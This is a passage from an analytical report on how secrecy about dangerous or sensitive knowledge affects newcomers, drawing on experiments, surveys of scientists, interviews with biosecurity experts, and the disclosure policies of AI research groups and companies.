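| Submissions | 99 | 236 | 319 |
| Distinct approaches tried | 19 | 25 | 27 |
| Best final score, out of 100 | 100 | 83 | 71 |
| Score reached by the top tenth | 94 | 61 | 47 |
| Median final score | 11 | 24 | 13 |

Immediate sharing reduced effort. About 14 per cent of the people in that group submitted something, compared with 19 per cent where attempts stayed private, and they reported working an average of 10 hours instead of 14. Yet the sharing group's best program was much better. Of the 33 people who submitted, 30 had read about 34 of other people's attempts each and improved on the most promising ones instead of starting afresh.

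The gain went mostly to the top scorers. The median score was no higher with immediate sharing than with none, so these results do not show that openness helps the average contributor. More than 40 people in the open group read other people's programs but never submitted their own, and in this they resemble newcomers to a research field. Nobody measured what they learned, so the table omits any benefit to them, just as Open Philanthropy's accounts omitted the hours it saved its readers.

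People who can see a successful approach also tend to copy it. That worked well here because the early leaders had found good approaches. If the first promising idea had been a dead end, a group that shared everything might have pursued it too. The group that waited a week kept nearly all the variety of approaches and had the highest median score. A delay may preserve independent thinking while still letting people build on one another's work.

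This is a hint at most, because each arrangement ran only once. Members of a group influenced one another, so for the best score the experiment has one observation of each arrangement, not 244. The prize rules also changed along with the disclosure rules, and some people may have stayed away because the top prize for a finished program was smaller. A commentary on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, pointed out that TopCoder calls itself "A Place to Compete", which may have encouraged competition over sharing. Researchers who want to prevent a pandemic might be less discouraged than contestants when others reuse their work. Even the private group would see everything after two weeks, whereas a silent expert may never publish, so the contest is better evidence about when to share than about whether to share.

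### Facts that only one person holds

A group can also choose badly when each member knows only some of the facts. Suppose three advisers must recommend one of two research projects. Project A has three advantages, and each adviser knows of a different one. Project B has two advantages, and all three advisers know of both. Each adviser sees one advantage for A and two for B, so all three prefer B. If they shared what they knew, they would see three advantages for A and choose it.

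In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus gave groups of four students descriptions of three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best given all the facts. When every member had all the facts, more than four-fifths of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided his good points among the members, fewer than a quarter did, although the members were free to share everything they knew. Psychologists call this second arrangement, in which no member alone has enough facts to identify the best option, a *hidden profile*.

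Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in 2012. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. They also mentioned far more of the facts everyone knew than of the facts only one member had. Groups did better when they discussed more of the scattered facts.

Discussion does not fully repair the damage, because people form a preference early and interpret later facts to fit it. Later experiments suggest that almost half of such groups would still choose wrongly even if their members exchanged every relevant fact. Delay therefore matters even in a field that plans to release its secrets eventually. A student who has spent three years on the wrong project may not change course when she finally hears the missing fact, so telling her early is worth more than telling her later.

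The eightfold figure does not measure how much silence harms a research field. The experimenters arranged the facts so that the scattered ones would reverse the decision, whereas much of what experts withhold probably wouldn't change anyone's plans. The tasks were also short, with little at stake. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, warns that groups in the laboratory usually receive more information than groups elsewhere, so the results may not carry over.

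The participants in these experiments also weren't hiding facts deliberately. Deliberate silence could do more damage, since discussion would never bring the fact out. But an expert who knows he is withholding something can tell the group that it is missing information, or advise it against Project B without explaining why. Members of a hidden-profile group usually don't know which of their facts the others lack, so they can't give such a warning.

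## Surveys and interviews: what newcomers lose

Experiments can measure what happens when members of a group hold back facts, but not how often working scientists do so or what a beginner loses as a result, so researchers have to ask them. Most of the surveys cover everyday withholding, which scientists do to protect their time, their next paper or their funding. Almost all the evidence on withholding information because it is dangerous comes from interviews with a few biosecurity experts and posts by people in the same small field.

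### Geneticists who refused to share

In 2000 Eric Campbell, a health-policy researcher at Harvard Medical School, and his colleagues sent a questionnaire to about 2,900 life scientists at the 100 American universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. About 64 per cent answered. According to the Harvard Gazette (2002), they included 1,240 geneticists and 600 others. Among geneticists who had asked a colleague for the information, data or materials behind a published finding, 47 per cent had been refused at least once in the previous three years.

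*Data-Sharing and Data-Withholding in the Genetics and the Life Sciences* (Campbell and Bendavid, 2003), however, reports from the same survey that only 10 per cent of requests were refused. The two figures are compatible, because a scientist who makes six requests, each with a 10 per cent chance of refusal, has a 47 per cent chance of at least one refusal. Even one can do damage, and about 28 per cent of geneticists said that refusals had left them unable to confirm published research.

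People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. But even if nobody who ignored the questionnaire had ever been refused, the figure would fall only from 47 per cent to about 30.

Only 12 per cent of the geneticists said that they had refused anyone. Perhaps a few scientists with sought-after materials turned away many people. Some people may also have counted an unanswered letter as a refusal when the recipient had only forgotten to reply. Other respondents may not have wanted to admit refusing.

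Among geneticists who had deliberately withheld something, 80 per cent said that it took too much effort to produce, 64 per cent that they were protecting a student's, postdoctoral researcher's or junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53 per cent that they were protecting their own. None of these reasons concerns danger. Few life scientists were thinking about deliberate misuse in 2000, so the survey is weak evidence of how many would withhold something for that reason today.

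Experts who withhold knowledge to protect juniors may help some newcomers while harming others. For example, a professor may refuse to share knowledge with a stranger's student in order to protect his own student.

Commercial interests also encourage secrecy. Campbell and Bendavid cite an earlier survey in which more than 80 per cent of life-science companies that funded university research said their contracts sometimes required secrecy until somebody had applied for a patent. They also questioned 79 of the 100 university patent and licensing officials they approached. Nearly all thought scientists should share freely after publication, but only 30.5 per cent thought they should do so before it. Newcomers choosing a project often most need that earlier sharing, because it tells them what other people are working on now.

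Researchers repeated the faculty survey in 2013, and 41 per cent of those approached answered. The proportions of scientists who had refused a request or had one refused had not changed measurably. But scientists now sent each other fewer requests, an average of 6.6 over three years instead of 8.4. They also sent an average of 8.4 requests to public archives, which many funders and journals had begun to require. People who don't know the scientist can use an archive as easily as those who do, but they don't get advice from it. Respondents in 2013 were less likely to say that sharing had led to new research or collaborations.

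### What trainees reported

In 2003, Vogeli and colleagues put similar questions to 1,077 second-year doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in the life sciences at 50 American universities, and published the results in *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* (2006). About 23 per cent had asked for something connected with published research and been refused, and about 21 per cent had been refused something connected with unpublished research. About 8 per cent had refused a request about their own published work.

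| What trainees said withholding had harmed | Share of trainees, per cent |
|---|---|
| The progress of their own research | 50.8 |
| The rate of discovery in their group | 48.5 |
| Their relationships with other academic scientists | 45.0 |
| The quality of their education | 33.0 |
| Communication within their group | 28.5 |

More trainees reported harm than had been refused anything. At most about 44 per cent had experienced a refusal, assuming that nobody had experienced both kinds. At least 7 per cent of trainees therefore blamed withholding for slowing their research although nobody had refused them anything. Somebody may have refused their supervisor, or they may have been giving a general impression.

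Vogeli and colleagues' survey of opinions does not justify their conclusion that withholding had "demonstrated negative effects", because a trainee whose project is going badly has an obvious motive to blame other people. Still, trainees whose requests had been refused were more likely to report harm to their education, and some described specific losses. Bioethics Today's *Research Secrecy Revealed* mentions trainees who gave up a line of research, could not confirm another scientist's results or had to publish late.

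This is the closest thing to a broad survey of what newcomers lose, although it measured ordinary withholding. The trainees surveyed usually knew what they were missing, because they had read a paper and wanted the data behind it. A graduate student whose senior colleague won't name the worst threat doesn't know what to ask for. She also can't easily get the information from somebody else or estimate how much she has lost, so a questionnaire like this one would probably miss much of it.

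### How scientists learn what to avoid

The sociologist Joanna Kempner and her colleagues studied knowledge that scientists consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce (Kempner, Perlis and Merz 2005, in *Science*). In ten pilot interviews, few researchers could easily recall deciding against a line of work, and most had little insight into what they did not do, or why, so the team used long interviews instead of the survey they had planned. They approached 95 researchers at leading American universities and interviewed 41 of them (43 per cent), including nine microbiologists, ten sociologists and nine people who studied drugs and alcohol.

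The 41 researchers said that informal pressures affected them more than formal rules, such as government regulations, though nearly half felt constrained by those rules. Seventeen described attempts to censure their work. Several had chosen to study mice or yeast instead of dogs because they feared animal-rights activists. According to a news summary of the study, one employer withdrew a graduate student's job offer on learning that the student had worked on race and intelligence. Kempner and her colleagues deliberately chose controversial fields and warned that their figures do not apply to science as a whole.

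Nearly all these examples concern fear of attack. The clearest example of restraint because of danger is one respondent's remark that "every microbiologist knows not to make a more virulent pathogen". Even that rule only restricts what microbiologists make and leaves open what they may say about the subject.

Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011), in *Forbidden Knowledge*, explain that researchers learn such limits from stories about colleagues who got into trouble. Some stories are famous, while others circulate only within one department or specialty but influence people just as strongly. For example, a drug researcher knew it was unwise to study controlled drinking by alcoholics because a colleague had lost his state funding over it and left the field. Someone who has not heard the stories may learn about a limit only after crossing it, when a legislator, journalist or activist objects.

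A newcomer without contacts is therefore more likely to get into trouble by accident, and one with contacts may learn to avoid a subject without learning whether the reason still holds. The interviewees had no consistent principle. About two-thirds agreed that scientists should report the truth whatever its social implications, and more than half agreed that society may limit what scientists study. At least 10 of the 41 must have agreed with both.

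Controversy can have lasting effects. In 2003 members of Congress and a religious lobby group attacked some federally funded studies. Kempner later approached 157 scientists responsible for the studies, and 112 responded. Cox (2008) reported in *'Chilling Effect'* that 51 per cent of those respondents now censored themselves. About half had removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and a quarter had dropped whole topics. But about a tenth said the attack had made them more determined to finish and publicise the work.

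### Newer surveys of self-censorship

More recent surveys mostly concern socially controversial findings. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, researchers interviewed 41 professors in 2021 and then surveyed 470. They asked about ten conclusions that many psychologists consider taboo. For each one, some professors were completely certain it was true and others were completely certain it was false. Those who were more confident that the conclusions were true also censored themselves more.

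A student who relies on professors' public statements would therefore overestimate how much the profession rejects these conclusions. She could also misjudge expert opinion in biosecurity if experts with one view of a threat stay quiet more often than those with another.

Tenured professors, who are very hard to dismiss, reported as much self-censorship and as much fear of losing their jobs as untenured professors did. So job security may not be enough to make a senior expert speak.

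Newcomers sometimes favour restriction more than their seniors do. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites surveys in America, Britain and Canada in which 9 to 25 per cent of academics, but 43 per cent of doctoral students, supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who reported controversial findings. Many people who want such restrictions hope to prevent harm, but the harm is usually to vulnerable groups or public attitudes, which is very different from helping somebody build a weapon.

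In an interview for Undark's *The Threat of Self-Censorship in Science* (2023), a researcher on this subject accepted that silence might be laudable if scientists could accurately predict a finding's effects on society. The researcher doubted that they can, and said nobody knows whether their fears are correct. The experts who predicted how novices would perform in the laboratory trial faced a much narrower question, and they still overestimated the danger.

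### Eleven biosecurity experts

The best source of evidence on silence motivated by danger is a set of interviews by 80,000 Hours, which spoke to more than a dozen biosecurity experts and published 11 answers about information hazards. The group included government policymakers, grantmakers, and researchers from universities and companies. All were at least mid-career, and 80,000 Hours chose people it considered trustworthy and established. It kept them anonymous so they could speak frankly.

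By a rough count, four of the 11 experts argue for more openness, one would disclose information publicly only when absolutely necessary, and the other six fall somewhere in between. This count is very weak evidence about the field. Even if 80,000 Hours had picked the 11 at random, the share of all such experts who favour more openness could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 69 per cent, so the reasons they give are more useful than the count.

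The expert who had struggled as a newcomer to define the problem blamed the belief that a few people from very similar backgrounds could solve it in one room. The expert thought secrecy causes people to overestimate some risks and underestimate others, and leaves outsiders doubting that there is anything to worry about. The expert had also met many early-career researchers who worried about misuse of their own work. Some didn't know that anyone was working on the problem, and others couldn't get into the field because they didn't know the right people. People in biosecurity lost these researchers' help because they didn't know about them.

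Another expert complained that a few people had "used information hazard concerns to accumulate a great deal of power and influence". The expert liked most of them but thought they made too many mistakes to deserve so much trust, at least on subjects where the expert knew enough to check their reasoning. The expert suspected that the group's picture of the threats also contained serious errors that outsiders could not find. Without a detailed account of the danger, people cannot easily set priorities, and the expert thought this was far worse for colleagues one or two levels down, some of whom became badly demoralised.

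This expert was usually unimpressed by the secrets people shared, as Beren Millidge was by secret ideas about AI. The expert still keeps them, because breaking a confidence would be uncooperative and would lose other people's trust. When members of a field keep each other's secrets like this, the field can remain more secretive than many of them would like, and a newcomer sees only that everybody is silent.

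Secrecy can also hamper people whose job is to prevent an attack. Companies that make DNA to order employ staff to check for dangerous orders. One expert said that the government tells these staff about some of the sequences it worries about but withholds others. The staff may then approve an order that an official would have recognised as a threat. The expert considered this the best argument against secrecy, and it is a strong one because the staff could act on a private warning at once.

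### The case for choosing an audience

The most cautious of the 11 experts worries mainly about attention hazards. This expert pointed out that in the early 1940s the possibility of an atomic bomb was among the most closely guarded secrets, and that in biology, too, just confirming that something is possible can be dangerous. The expert therefore thinks carefully about whom to tell about even broad categories of threat, and wants biosecurity to recruit more specialists but never to become a mass movement.

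Others were similarly cautious. One gives facts and details to national-security officials, speaks more generally to other biosecurity specialists, and may not mention misuse to the public at all. Another would stop publicising the genetic sequences of newly found germs that might cause a pandemic, because making DNA has become much easier. A third is annoyed by colleagues who find an alarming paper and then write another explaining exactly how to misuse it.

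None of the four who favour openness asks anyone to publish recipes, and the most cautious expert will share information with chosen people, so they disagree mainly about whom to include. Before sharing information, one expert asks whether it is needed to inspire action, whether the listener has the power to take that action, and whether the listener can be discreet. If any answer is no, the expert thinks hard about whether to share it and often consults colleagues.

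These are sensible questions to ask about a minister, but a graduate student will nearly always fail the second because she has no power yet. She may never gain any if nobody will teach her the subject. A fair version of the test would also count what the listener might do later.

One of the experts who favour openness stressed that fixing weaknesses often takes political action and money. After scientists made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in a laboratory, this expert decided to publicise the risk because governments were neglecting it and could do something about it. The expert also argued that capable adversaries already read the scientific literature, while incapable ones could not use a new idea. This argument leaves out people with capabilities in between, for whom Shevlane and Dafoe think publication matters most.

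One expert said that diplomacy stops people from accusing countries of running weapons programmes, and thought that information was more often withheld because it was politically sensitive than because it was directly dangerous. This expert takes information hazards seriously, but finds it irritating when colleagues can't discuss important subjects.

### Deference and approved ideas

Some people lower in the hierarchy have described the same problems in public. In 2023 a member of the effective altruism movement's biosecurity community published a forum post that drew on comments from colleagues and a mentor. The writer complained that juniors defer to seniors and concentrate on a few approved projects, and explained why juniors find it hard to learn better judgement.

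Senior people disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss, so a newcomer cannot learn a single standard by watching them. If she goes too far, whoever corrects her may have to explain the danger, which could spread the dangerous information. She could learn from long private conversations with staff at Open Philanthropy, which at the time largely controlled efforts to bring new people into this community, but they had very little time. It is safer for her to stay with ideas everybody already approves of. One researcher quoted in the post complained of being asked too often whether they would work on protective equipment or ultraviolet light, as if those were the only options.

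Franz and Alexanian heard similar complaints from established experts in a companion set of 14 anonymous interviews about misconceptions in biosecurity. One thought that some senior people were overconfident in their understanding of the threats, and that many others deferred to them too readily. Another described how a confident authority's claim can be accepted as fact for years because nobody questions it. Neither expert blamed secrecy for this, and people defer to authority in open fields too, but there a sceptical student can at least look up the evidence.

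Silence also weakens policy advice. The 2023 post gives the example of stockpiling powered respirators. At $500 each, enough for 1 per cent of the world's population would cost $40 billion. They would last about five years, so the stockpile would cost about $8 billion a year before storage. An official would want to know why ordinary masks or a smaller stockpile would not be enough. The full answer depends on what an extreme pandemic might look like, which advocates are reluctant to describe. The writer's mentor said such advice had made other biosecurity specialists suspicious of the movement, and a sympathetic professor could not see how its members hoped to solve a problem whose nature they could not discuss.

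These are anecdotes from people who wanted change. In the comments, the head of a grants programme was hopeful about discussing safer topics more openly, such as how to maintain the international norm against biological weapons. That would help a student choose among approaches, though she would still have to trust others about the size of the threat.

### Whether danger is the real reason

In the earlier forum post *Bioinfohazards*, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish accept that some biological information is dangerous and describe several ways it could cause harm. But they complain that people in effective altruism use the word "infohazard" to end conversations, even about information that is already public, and then say that the reasons are too dangerous to explain. They imagine a talented biology graduate who sees little discussion of the worst risks, concludes that the movement doesn't take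 them seriously, and goes to work on something else. Their real example of deterred researchers concerns a different problem, in which laboratories gave up work on germs because of costly regulations.

A historical example in the same post is better evidence for letting juniors talk. In the early 1970s, Janet Mertz, a graduate student, told people outside her laboratory about an experiment it might do with a tumour virus. One of them, Robert Pollack, warned her supervisor, Paul Berg, about a danger the laboratory had not fully considered. If Mertz had treated the idea as too sensitive to mention, Pollack could not have warned Berg.

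Gregory Lewis, first author on *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, replied to the post. He agreed with most of its advice about what is risky to discuss but thought information hazards were often, perhaps usually, not the main reason for discretion. Biosecurity is a mature field with powerful interests and delicate politics. Lewis had three degrees and about five years' experience in medicine and public health, yet he was among the less experienced people at most expert meetings. A clumsy public remark by a newcomer could discredit a good idea or alienate officials whose support it needed. Established specialists who had taken a risk by supporting effective altruists were also nervous about many inexperienced people following them into the field.

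A co-author of the post replied that people had shut down several of their conversations about disease even when they had been careful. The co-author thought many people in the movement understood the idea of an infohazard better than biology. Both may be right, since Lewis was describing expert meetings and the co-author was describing conversations among enthusiasts.

The author also asked Lewis whether his good ideas usually turned out to have been tried already. He said this was somewhat true, because governments spend billions of dollars on related problems. In his experience, the greater difficulty was winning support from the people who could put an idea into practice. He therefore advised newcomers to build knowledge, credibility and a network.

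This is probably good career advice, but it weakens the usual defence of silence. If experts keep quiet mainly to protect relationships and avoid political mistakes, they cannot justify their silence by the size of a possible catastrophe. They would have to show that frank discussion by newcomers sets back good policies, and Lewis's evidence for that is his impressions of the field. He could also tell newcomers plainly that the subject is politically delicate. He did so in this exchange, and one reader thanked both sides for the explanation.

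### People missing from the evidence

The experts whom 80,000 Hours and Franz and Alexanian interviewed were all established, so what they say about juniors comes from memory or observation. Nobody interviewed the people who gave up. An expert who entered the field despite the secrecy may underestimate how many others did not, or may remember her own difficulties as worse than they were. People who write forum posts about a problem are more likely than their colleagues to have suffered from it.

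The sources also share contributors. Tessa Alexanian co-wrote the guidance that defends caution, helped conduct the interviews about misconceptions and commented on a draft of the critical 2023 post. Lewis helped write the standard paper on information hazards in biology and then answered its critics. This is normal in a small field and not improper, but when several of these sources agree, their agreement may reflect the opinions of the same few dozen people.

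Researchers could survey 100 people chosen at random from those who applied for a biosecurity course, job or grant five years earlier, including people who have since left the field. If nearly all of them answered, the researchers could estimate the share who had abandoned a project or left for lack of information to within about 10 percentage points. Nobody appears to have done this, so the size of the loss in biosecurity remains unknown, although the interviews are good evidence that it exists.

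### Skill that passes from person to person

Newcomers also miss a great deal that nobody is deliberately hiding. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser, whose design was already in print. No team he studied got one working from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one. Advice from someone who knew the theory but had never built a working laser was not enough. Builders had sometimes got a detail right without realising it mattered, so they could not have put it in a paper.

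In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons, based partly on interviews with American designers. The designers relied on judgement learned from older colleagues and from tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that if design and testing stopped for long enough, people might partly lose the ability to make such weapons, even with all the documents still in the archives.

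Biosecurity experts disagree about how far this applies to their subject. One expert whom Franz and Alexanian interviewed said that turning a germ into a weapon takes obscure skills that nobody learns in graduate school, and that even governments have struggled with it. Another thought this barrier was already low decades ago and is lower now. That expert criticised a book about the Soviet weapons programme for relying on former weapons scientists, who would naturally exaggerate how special their craft was. The same objection applies to MacKenzie and Spinardi's designers, but much less to Collins, since anyone could see whether a laser worked.

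An outsider can't settle this dispute, partly because some of the evidence is classified. The laboratory trial of novices doesn't settle it either, because some participants seemed to lack manual skill while others had chosen the wrong materials. Crawford and colleagues expect information to become the main obstacle as machines take over more laboratory work.

To the extent that people learn the skill through personal contact, an expert's public silence keeps less from attackers than she may think, because most of them could not have used what she would have written. A trained biologist who turned to terrorism would be a serious exception, already having the skill and perhaps lacking only the idea. Keeping quiet about which ideas are worth pursuing therefore protects more than keeping quiet about general background.

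The same silence does more to widen the gap between newcomers. Suppose a beginner needs to know ten things. Four are in print, three are skills people learn by working beside an expert, and three are facts experts tell only to people they trust. A student whose supervisor knows the experts can learn all ten, while an equally able student elsewhere learns four. If the experts published the three facts, the second student would know seven. That would halve the gap, but she would still need somebody to teach her the three skills.

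One expert told Franz and Alexanian that a common mistake in biosecurity is failing to go out and talk to people, since most information "still isn't written down". But newcomers can learn this way only if people answer them. *Audit experiment exposes challenges and possible bias in scientific data sharing* describes an experiment in which scientists received requests for data from fictitious people. The sender's gender and the standing of their university made no detectable difference, but requests under Chinese-sounding names had a response rate 7 percentage points lower than those under Anglo-Saxon names. The finding about universities is encouraging, although all the senders were strangers, so the experiment did not test the advantage of knowing somebody.

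A field that teaches mainly through personal contact will tend to recruit people who already know its members. These recruits have learned the field's assumptions from those members, so they are less likely to notice when an assumption is wrong. This adds to Karnofsky's worry about where the next informed critics will come from. Their votes on whether to release something dangerous would also be less useful, because they would tend to share the same mistakes.

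## Observed practice: how research organisations withhold and share

A newcomer who asks a senior expert about a dangerous subject can rarely tell what rule, if any, the expert is following. A few organisations have published their rules, so outsiders can compare those rules with what the organisations later shared. Most examples come from AI, where safety groups and companies both withhold a great deal, often for different reasons.

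### Private research at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, was among the first groups to work on AI alignment. MIRI's *2018 Update* announced that most of its research would become "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

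MIRI feared that a theory of controllable AI might also help people build more powerful AI. It illustrated the problem with two older ideas. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors, which makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to inventing software that can. MIRI would gladly have shared ideas like interval arithmetic, but it could not tell in advance which ideas those were, because the consequences might take five or ten years to appear.

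This uncertainty had also begun to inhibit its researchers, who avoided thoughts whose implications they had not yet worked out. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside. The new policy let them have an idea first and judge its danger later, before sharing it. The evidence for this benefit was the researchers' own impressions.

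MIRI's other reasons had little to do with danger. Its staff could work faster without having to explain half-formed ideas to a wide audience, and it thought few outsiders would get much from such ideas anyway. So it would probably have published less even if all its work had been harmless.

MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. It would be harder to recruit and judge new researchers, get outside criticism and persuade donors, and keeping secrets would take effort and cause social friction. MIRI promised to work hard on recruitment. Slower progress by researchers elsewhere was the only drawback that MIRI said did not much worry it, and also the one that mainly affected other people.

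Critics say that the policy slowed allies more than rivals, and MIRI's own account partly supports them. MIRI wrote that AI developers made no practical use of its theories, so they would have learned little from early publication. The people most likely to read its work were safety researchers with the same interests, and MIRI conceded that the policy would make it harder to collaborate with them. It invited them to get in touch or join the staff, but that is little help to a student nobody at MIRI knows. MIRI's worry about distant consequences is a good reason to be careful with a finished theory, but a weaker reason to withhold early notes that hardly anyone except allies would read.

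In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research it had begun in 2017 had so far largely failed, and that senior staff no longer had enough hope in it to continue. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since most ambitious research also fails when done openly. But MIRI had predicted that secrecy would speed up its work significantly, and outsiders cannot test this because they have seen little of what the researchers tried. For the same reason, they may spend years on the same dead ends.

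In 2018 MIRI said it had no interest in outreach. In January 2024 it announced it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. An organisation that wants to persuade the public has to explain its reasons, and MIRI now does so at length, including in a book for general readers its leaders published in 2025.

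### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sets out the rules of a London company that worked on alignment. Conjecture wanted to hold back anything that would help others build powerful AI sooner, and it gave each project one of three levels:

- *Secret* information may go only to people on a written list.
- *Private* information may go to certain groups, such as the staff of two organisations.
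- *Public* information may go to anyone.

Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, acted as "infohazard coordinator" and had access to every secret and private project. Any employee could ask him to make a new project secret, and he had to agree unless he could justify a refusal. A secret project could become private only if he and every member consented. A private project could become public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders consented. When Conjecture published the policy, it was still asking people to serve as those outsiders.

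These rules make it much easier to start a secret than to end one, as did America's wartime secrecy orders on patents. Conjecture's outside reviewers could correct an overconfident team's mistake in wanting to publish, but nobody outside could overrule a single anxious member who opposed publication.

Conjecture justified its small groups by calculating that if 30 people each have a 99 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 74 per cent. The table adds the same calculation for a group of five.

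| Chance that each person keeps the secrets | Chance that all 5 do | Chance that all 30 do |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

The calculation assumes that people leak independently and that every leak matters equally. It is still a good reason to keep a list short, though a short list would not help much if colleagues were only 90 per cent reliable.

Two of Conjecture's rules would help an outsider. The policy covered only knowledge that makes AI more capable, and it expressly excluded anything that was merely embarrassing or bad for the company's reputation. Employees were also supposed to admit, if asked directly, that they were following a secrecy policy and explain why. With such an answer, the student at the conference could at least have ruled out some other motives for silence.

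Conjecture also told staff to share sensitive information by word of mouth where possible. This prevents accidental leaks, but it may leave no document to publish once the danger has passed. The company wrote that, ideally, people with no need to know would not learn how many secret projects existed. So although the rules are public, outsiders cannot tell how often or how well Conjecture used them.

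### A call to stop publishing

In 2024 a writer in the AI safety community went further and urged people to stop publishing ideas about AI almost entirely. The writer argued that nearly any insight into how AI works is an exfohazard, because the people trying to make AI powerful far outnumber those trying to make it safe and have far more money. The writer therefore said researchers should ask whether an idea helps safety more than it helps the race to build powerful AI, and thought the answer was almost always no, even for research into what happens inside AI models.

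Asking who gains more is sensible, and resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's question about attackers and defenders. But the writer also thought the size of the effect hardly matters, so a researcher should withhold an idea that helps the wrong side even slightly. This ignores the loss to people who would have learned from the idea. The writer admitted that no system existed for sharing such research privately, and suggested that people keep their ideas to themselves or find something else to do. A beginner who followed this advice would not learn whether her ideas were any good.

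The most persuasive reply came from a researcher who accepted the need for some care. He argued that ideas which greatly advance AI are hard to find, and that developers ignore most suggestions because they already have too many. They lack evidence about which ideas work. He also thought that safety researchers need to understand how leading developers expect to build powerful AI, and that fear of saying something dangerous easily becomes fear of thinking about the subject. This matches Beren Millidge's complaint that secret ideas escape criticism.

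Another reply added that newcomers often overestimate how new their insights are because they do not know how far the best companies have got. It also offered a more practical rule, that researchers should think again before publishing a trick if they have both found that it makes training cheaper and confirmed by experiment that it works. People seldom do this by accident while studying safety, so the rule would not restrict most safety research.

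Others defended part of the original argument, pointing out that work which makes AI more helpful to customers can bring developers more money and so speed up the race, even if the work seems harmless. That effect is real, but it would apply to much ordinary software too. One critic asked whether the rule would also forbid research on music software or on how animals see, and nobody offered a clear boundary.

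### What AI companies stopped publishing

AI companies have withheld both models and knowledge, with different effects. When OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it kept the largest version back for fear of misuse but published a paper on how it worked. It released the full model that November. In March 2023 it launched GPT-4, which millions of people could soon use, but the technical report did not give the model's size, training data or training method.

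OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for withholding information. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more at that point, though he expected safety to matter more later. His answer is useful because companies rarely rank their motives in public. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for papers on generative AI that it considered strategic.

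The best measure of the general trend is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main AI models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

The 17-point fall exaggerates the change. The 2025 edition scored four companies for the first time, and they averaged less than 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only about 6 points. That figure includes a 31-point rise for IBM, and the other eight fell by nearly 11 points on average. The researchers had also made several criteria stricter, which may explain part of that decline.

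Some companies clearly became more secretive. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent a year earlier. Six of the 13 companies it scored, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and design.

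Companies disclosed more about how they tested their models' capabilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model trained on the questions can score well without being very capable, so outsiders need to know the extent of the overlap before trusting the result.

### Safety reasons and commercial ones

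One way to separate the two motives is to look at information that could hardly help anyone cause harm. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about energy use, carbon emissions or water. A rival might use the energy figure to estimate how much computing a model needed. A terrorist would learn nothing from it, so fear of misuse cannot explain this silence.

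IBM scored 95, the index's highest score so far, which shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other firms, whose managers may demand such information, and its models are not among the most powerful, so its example is weaker evidence of what the leading developers could safely publish. Wan and colleagues found that five of the best-known companies scored close to the middle, and suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a very high one.

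Companies also give away models without explaining how they made them. Many developers release a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, so anybody can download and run it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases of this kind and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. Withholding the recipe makes more sense if a company fears competitors or copyright lawsuits than if it mainly fears misuse, because a criminal can use the model without the recipe.

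Withholding a model can prevent customers from misusing it, but does not remove every danger. The business magazine Inc. Russia, relaying a report by Axios, wrote that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their companies could safely release their most powerful systems, which the companies were using only internally. Anthropic replied that keeping a model from the public does not by itself make it safe, because risks remain when staff use it. Outsiders could not judge how serious these risks were, since the companies had not published what the models could do.

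Nobody cited danger to justify OpenAI's secrecy about its mathematical work. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes how the company published more than 700 papers in October 2026 that an unreleased model had produced. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only ten of the proofs came with OpenAI's instructions to the model and a summary of its attempts. Mathematicians could read the answers but mostly could not study how the model had found them or how often similar efforts had failed.

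Later that month OpenAI announced a proof about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but did not publish it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a committee of five physicists had the 1,147-page proof and wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. Waiting may save others from wasting time on a mistake, but outside readers are good at finding mistakes too. A team at Cambridge had already found that the computer-checked version of an earlier OpenAI proof did not match the accompanying paper, though the team's leader thought the result itself was probably sound.

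### Contracts that keep staff quiet

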